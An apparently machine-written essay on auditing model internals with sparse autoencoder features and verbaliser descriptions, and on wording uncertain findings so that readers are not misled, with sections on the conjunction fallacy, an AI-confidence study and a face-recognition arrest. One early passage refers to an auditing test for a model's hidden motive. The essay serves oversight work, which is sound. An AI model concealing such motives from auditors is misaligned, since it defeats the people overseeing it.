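A *sparse autoencoder* describes an activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned collection. Training produces these features without names, so a person or another model looks at the texts where a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "Korean kings".

Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, all of them about royalty, and most strongly in 30 about Korean kings. Someone who looks only at the strongest examples may label it "Korean kings", which misses 70 of the 100 passages. The label "history" is too broad. If 1,000 passages fit it, including all 100 with the active feature, then 90% of its predictions are wrong. An examiner needs examples where the feature is only weakly active to catch the first mistake, and passages that fit the label but leave the feature inactive to catch the second.

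A label can also predict a feature's activity for the wrong reason. If every passage about royalty in the collection came from an encyclopedia, the label "encyclopedia style" might predict the feature as well as "royalty" does. Šekrst and Geld note that such a label may fail when the data change. Testing both labels on passages about royalty from novels would distinguish them.

In the auditing test, the sparse autoencoder's features were too narrow to reliably help auditors find the motive. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes and others for individual habits, but none for the motive that connected them. Features can also be too broad to confirm the details of a verbaliser's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the two methods, but the descriptions were often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history can support a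 description's theme but not the name of a king.

Even an accurate label for a feature doesn't establish that the model relies on it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied features in GPT-2 small that were active for particular names. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Switching off one feature weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but with 15 switched off at once, the model still chose the right name for 98% of prompts. The features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have less effect on the answer. These results come from one old, very small model on one task, so the pattern may not be general, but they are a reason to test a label before relying on it.

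### A procedure for an auditor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. An auditor could combine these checks to investigate a case like this in five steps.

1. Read the descriptions for themes. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to cover a very long transcript, so the auditor should choose tokens before and during the odd behavior. In the Russian case, the theme was that the user was really a Russian speaker. Names, quotations and motives stay out of the findings for now.

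2. Check recurrence. The researchers counted mentions of languages in five transcripts that each switched to a different one. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently and well before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. That comparison matters because a verbaliser might mention foreign languages at random. The auditor should also check a sample of claims against the transcript and record how many are false.

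3. Test the claim against close false alternatives. If the transcript can settle the matter, the auditor should read the transcript. Otherwise, the auditor can write several accounts that differ in one detail, such as "Ukrainian" instead of "Russian", and ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to choose using only the descriptions. Repeating this with descriptions from an unrelated transcript shows how much the wording gives away. An alternative may also be testable directly. The Russian case involved a prompt that mentioned vodka, so perhaps that word alone had triggered the switch. The researchers changed it to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.

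4. Intervene on the detail. The auditor changes only the disputed words in the description, reconstructs both versions and adds the difference to the model's activation. For example, changing "Russian" to "Spanish" should make a Spanish reply more likely if the detail is right. A random change of the same size provides a comparison. If the edit barely alters the reconstruction, Šekrst and Geld advise marking the claim as unverified, because the reconstruction score never supported it. Evidence from outside the model can help as well. In this case, the researchers found faulty training examples in which the prompts were in English but the replies were still in the original language.

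5. Only then report the detail. Šekrst and Geld recommend separate fields for what identifies a state and what the state supposedly does, with untested claims about its role marked as hypotheses. They also recommend reporting the error rate from step 2 and treating it as a minimum for the claims that nobody can check. If 70% of the checkable details were false, an untested motive from the same descriptions shouldn't go into the findings. For exploratory work, the first two steps may be enough, since the only cost of a wrong lead is the time spent following it. A decision to withhold or retrain a model needs all five.

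## How specific claims mislead readers and how to word them

An untested motive named in an auditor's report may be false, and it may also make the rest of the report more convincing. Adding a detail can never make an account more probable, but people often think it does.

### When detail makes a claim more believable

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The students had to choose which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman argued that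 people judge how well a statement fits the description, and "feminist" fits Linda much better than "bank teller" does.

Expertise did little to prevent this error. When physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, on average 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. At a 1982 forecasting conference, one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

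Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a secretive businessman with a smuggling conviction and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. One group's list included the finding that he had killed an employee, and the other group's list added "to prevent him from talking to the police". Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has the most effect when it is plausible but doesn't come to mind immediately. Many of the explanations AI systems give for a failure or for another model's behavior are also plausible but not immediately obvious.

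Critics reply that people may not be making an error. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) points out that "probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary speech. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word, as the Linda problem uses it, to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations gave it a mathematical meaning. Someone who thinks the question is about which story is more credible can reasonably choose the feminist bank teller.

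This probably explains some of the answers, but people make the same choice when nobody mentions probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the detailed one. In another experiment, 125 students played for real money on the rolls of a die, and 65% bet on a sequence that could come up only if a shorter one they could have chosen came up too.

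A large replication also found the effect, but only in one of two cases. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a label. Each person saw only one label. The average estimate was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Rewording the second label to make "and" less ambiguous hardly changed the result. But for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, "Republicans and artists" got a slightly lower estimate than "Republicans". So a detail doesn't always make a claim more believable, and it is hard to predict when it will.

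The most helpful wording used counts and showed the broad and narrow claims together. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Counts didn't prevent the error in the replication, possibly because no one saw the broad and narrow labels together.

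Spelling out the logic was less effective. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the broad statement to explicitly cover both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers, 57% still rated the detailed statement as more likely. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) found that having adults think aloud reduced the error in judgments about people, but not in a game with stated odds.

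### Trivial details in testimony

A detail can also make its source look more reliable. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. College students read a summary of a criminal trial in which one eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence eyewitness said he wasn't. Depending on the version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi".

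The brand names made a large difference, but only when the prosecution's witness said she couldn't remember the items. In that case, 47% of the students voted to convict after reading the vague version and 6% after reading the detailed one. When nobody asked the prosecution's witness about the items, the detail had no significant effect. The students seem to have reasoned that the witness who remembered the sweets must also remember the culprit's face better.

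That inference may be wrong. Bell cites research from 1981 in which people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about minor details. He also reports four later studies in which minor details had no significant effect on how honest a person seemed. Detail therefore seems to persuade mainly when it suggests that one source knows more than another. An investigator who says "I can't tell which model wrote this" may look less competent than an AI system that confidently names a version number, even if that answer is a guess.

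### The case for precise answers

Listeners have good reasons to want detail. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked people to compare estimates of differing precision. 90% of participants preferred "140–150" to "50–300" as estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, even though they knew the right answer was 159.

Preferring the narrow range makes sense if the aim is to learn roughly how many members there were. Its midpoint, 145 countries, is only 14 away from the truth, while a range of 50 to 300 is almost uninformative. But this reasoning applies only when a near miss is useful, and an accusation against someone who looks like the thief is simply wrong.

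People who make estimates seem to respond to this preference. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer to each of 42 questions. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time, and the typical participant would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%. The widths were still informative, because people generally gave wider ranges when their errors were larger. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading a range as a sign of how large the error might be, not as a guarantee. They also note that a speaker gets credit for precision immediately, while the truth may not come out until much later.

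Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to be and found that those who knew little often gave a precise answer they weren't confident in, apparently to avoid an uninformative one. A "don't know" option let them avoid giving such answers. Similarly, a report form with a compulsory field for "root cause" or "model version" encourages guessing.

The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author defend such guesses as a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. If someone asks who will win the Republican nomination, "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right than "Trump", but less useful. Tversky and Kahneman had already considered a similar principle, that a speaker should choose the message for which information value times probability of being true is highest. This is the expected-score rule with no penalty for errors. They doubted that the principle fully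 explained their results, because people also made the error in bets and numerical estimates, where being informative brings no reward.

The defence works when both sides understand that the claim is a guess. It doesn't justify writing "A1 wrote this" in a report for a reader who will act on the claim without knowing whether its probability was 0.34 or 0.99.

### What readers take from AI explanations

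Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an AI answer from its wording. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and, usually, its explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations left out.

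Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were most confident with the long explanations and least confident with the third kind, but at telling right answers from wrong ones they scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the third kind.

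For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the model to explain its answer after it had already chosen one. The explanation therefore couldn't have contributed to the choice, yet it still persuaded readers.

"I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence and "I am sure" raised it, for all three models. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

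Their own answers didn't improve, however. In the multiple-choice tests, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader can't find a better one.

The models in this study are old, the questions were deliberately harder than usual for them, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. An engineer who can open the log is better able to check an answer than they were. Each answer had a single expression of confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate figures for the verdict and each detail would help. It does show that readers respond to stated confidence, which is necessary for separate figures to work.

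The hedges need a sound basis too. Steyvers and colleagues produced them by instructing the models to mention that they were sure or unsure. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity but, under instructions to sound unsure, falsely added that they might be moving in different directions. A confidence figure should therefore come from the system's record on similar cases, not from a request to sound cautious.

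Zhang and colleagues, who developed the image detector EviDet, argue that a false explanation makes a wrong verdict harder to catch, and that in court or in journalism a wrong verdict with a convincing explanation does more damage than a wrong verdict alone. They didn't test this on readers. The results on explanation length make their argument plausible, but those results come from general-knowledge questions, not forensic reports.

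### From lead to arrest in Detroit

The arrest of Robert Williams shows that people can treat even a properly worded lead as an identification. In October 2018, someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a face-recognition search on an image from the shop's security video, and the search returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. In their report to the Detroit police, the state police warned that the match was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and did not justify an arrest.

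A Detroit detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop, who hadn't been there during the theft and had only watched the video. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to get a warrant. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

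The warning was intact when the lead reached the Detroit police, but it lost its effect when the line-up turned "the software found a similar face" into "a witness identified him". Both statements depended on the same resemblance, although the second sounds like independent confirmation. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, and the contractor compared the photographs with her memory of that video. She would have been almost as likely to pick an innocent man who looked enough like the thief as the thief himself, so her choice added very little evidence.

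The warning called for further investigation but didn't specify what kind would count. Police could have tested the lead with evidence unrelated to Williams's face, such as where he was that afternoon. Detroit paid $300,000 in 2024 to settle his lawsuit, and the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

### A format for reports

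A report can reduce these risks if it does four things:

1. State the verdict first, with its confidence and the reason for that confidence.
2. Give each finer claim its own sentence, confidence and basis. If two pieces of evidence come from the same source, say so.
3. List the alternatives that are still possible, including causes or sources that nobody has named.
4. Say what each level justifies doing now, and which check has to come before the next step.

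The experiments suggest stating probabilities as counts out of the same 100 cases, which makes it easier to see that a detail can't be more probable than the verdict. They also suggest allowing "not established" as an entry at every level, so that nobody has to invent a cause to complete the form. Reasons that wouldn't change the reader's decision should go in an appendix, since extra explanation can raise confidence without adding information.

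Suppose an AI system writes this about a failure at an online shop:

> The outage came from the payment service. Tuesday's release gave it the wrong port number for its database, as the refused connections in the log confirm. Rolling back the release will restore payments.

All three sentences sound equally certain. Now suppose that the shop's engineers have records of 100 earlier outages with the same symptoms. They could rewrite the paragraph like this:

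> The fault is probably in the payment service, where 90 of 100 similar outages began, so we recommend switching customers to the backup payment provider now. We don't know the cause. Of those 90 outages, 50 came from configuration errors (including 35 from a wrong port number), 25 from a stopped database and 15 from faulty code. The log shows refused connections, which either a wrong port or a stopped database can cause. We suspect Tuesday's release only because of its timing. Before rolling anything back, we recommend spending two minutes comparing the port number in the configuration with the one the database uses. If they match, the next step is to check whether the database is running.

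The wrong port number is still the most likely single cause, and the engineers should still check it first. But from the new version they also learn that it was the cause in only 35 of 100 similar cases, and that they can't confirm the cause from the log. They can also judge the two actions separately. Switching to the backup provider makes sense whatever went wrong inside the payment service, but rolling back the release could waste time or remove a needed security fix if the real problem is a stopped database.

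The counts also help when someone shortens the report. A manager who passes on only the first paragraph will pass on a claim that is probably true and an action it supports. In the original version, the sentence about the port is the most quotable.

### Will anyone read the qualifications?

One objection is that busy readers will skip the careful wording and look for a name. The Williams case supports this, because a plain warning in the report didn't prevent the arrest. But in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants lowered their confidence when an answer began with "I am not sure". The two findings are compatible, because those participants only had to judge one answer, with the hedge in the same sentence, whereas the warning about Williams had to be passed along several times by people who wanted to solve a case.

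Putting the qualification inside the claim therefore seems safest. "Possible match, not yet checked against any other evidence" is harder to separate from its warning than a name with a notice above it. As Ellinger and Groh point out about dates, a general "probably" also leaves the reader guessing which part is in doubt, so the hedge has to be next to the uncertain part.

A report that opens with a nearly certain verdict could make the doubtful details after it more believable. Lewandowsky's *The dark side of easy questions* describes a similar effect in research by Michael and Garry, where jurors had more confidence in a witness's accuracy if the witness had started out highly confident. Putting the verdict first is still reasonable because it is what most readers need, but this risk is a reason to give the first uncertain detail its own figure immediately.

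The other objection is that layered wording sounds evasive. The United Nations example shows that this is a danger for an answer that is only broad, since people may prefer a narrow answer even when they know it is wrong. But Goren and colleagues found that readers generally preferred AI answers with the unreliable details made less specific. A layered report partly avoids the choice between a broad and a narrow answer, because it still names the most likely port, model or suspect and adds how likely that is. No one has tested whether readers see this as frank or evasive, but an organisation could easily do so by giving both versions of a report to different staff and comparing what they do next.

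Wording shouldn't be the only safeguard where a mistake would be serious. The Detroit settlement restricts what the police may do with a match, however confident an officer is in it. The online shop could likewise set up its release system to block a rollback until someone has recorded the result of the port check.
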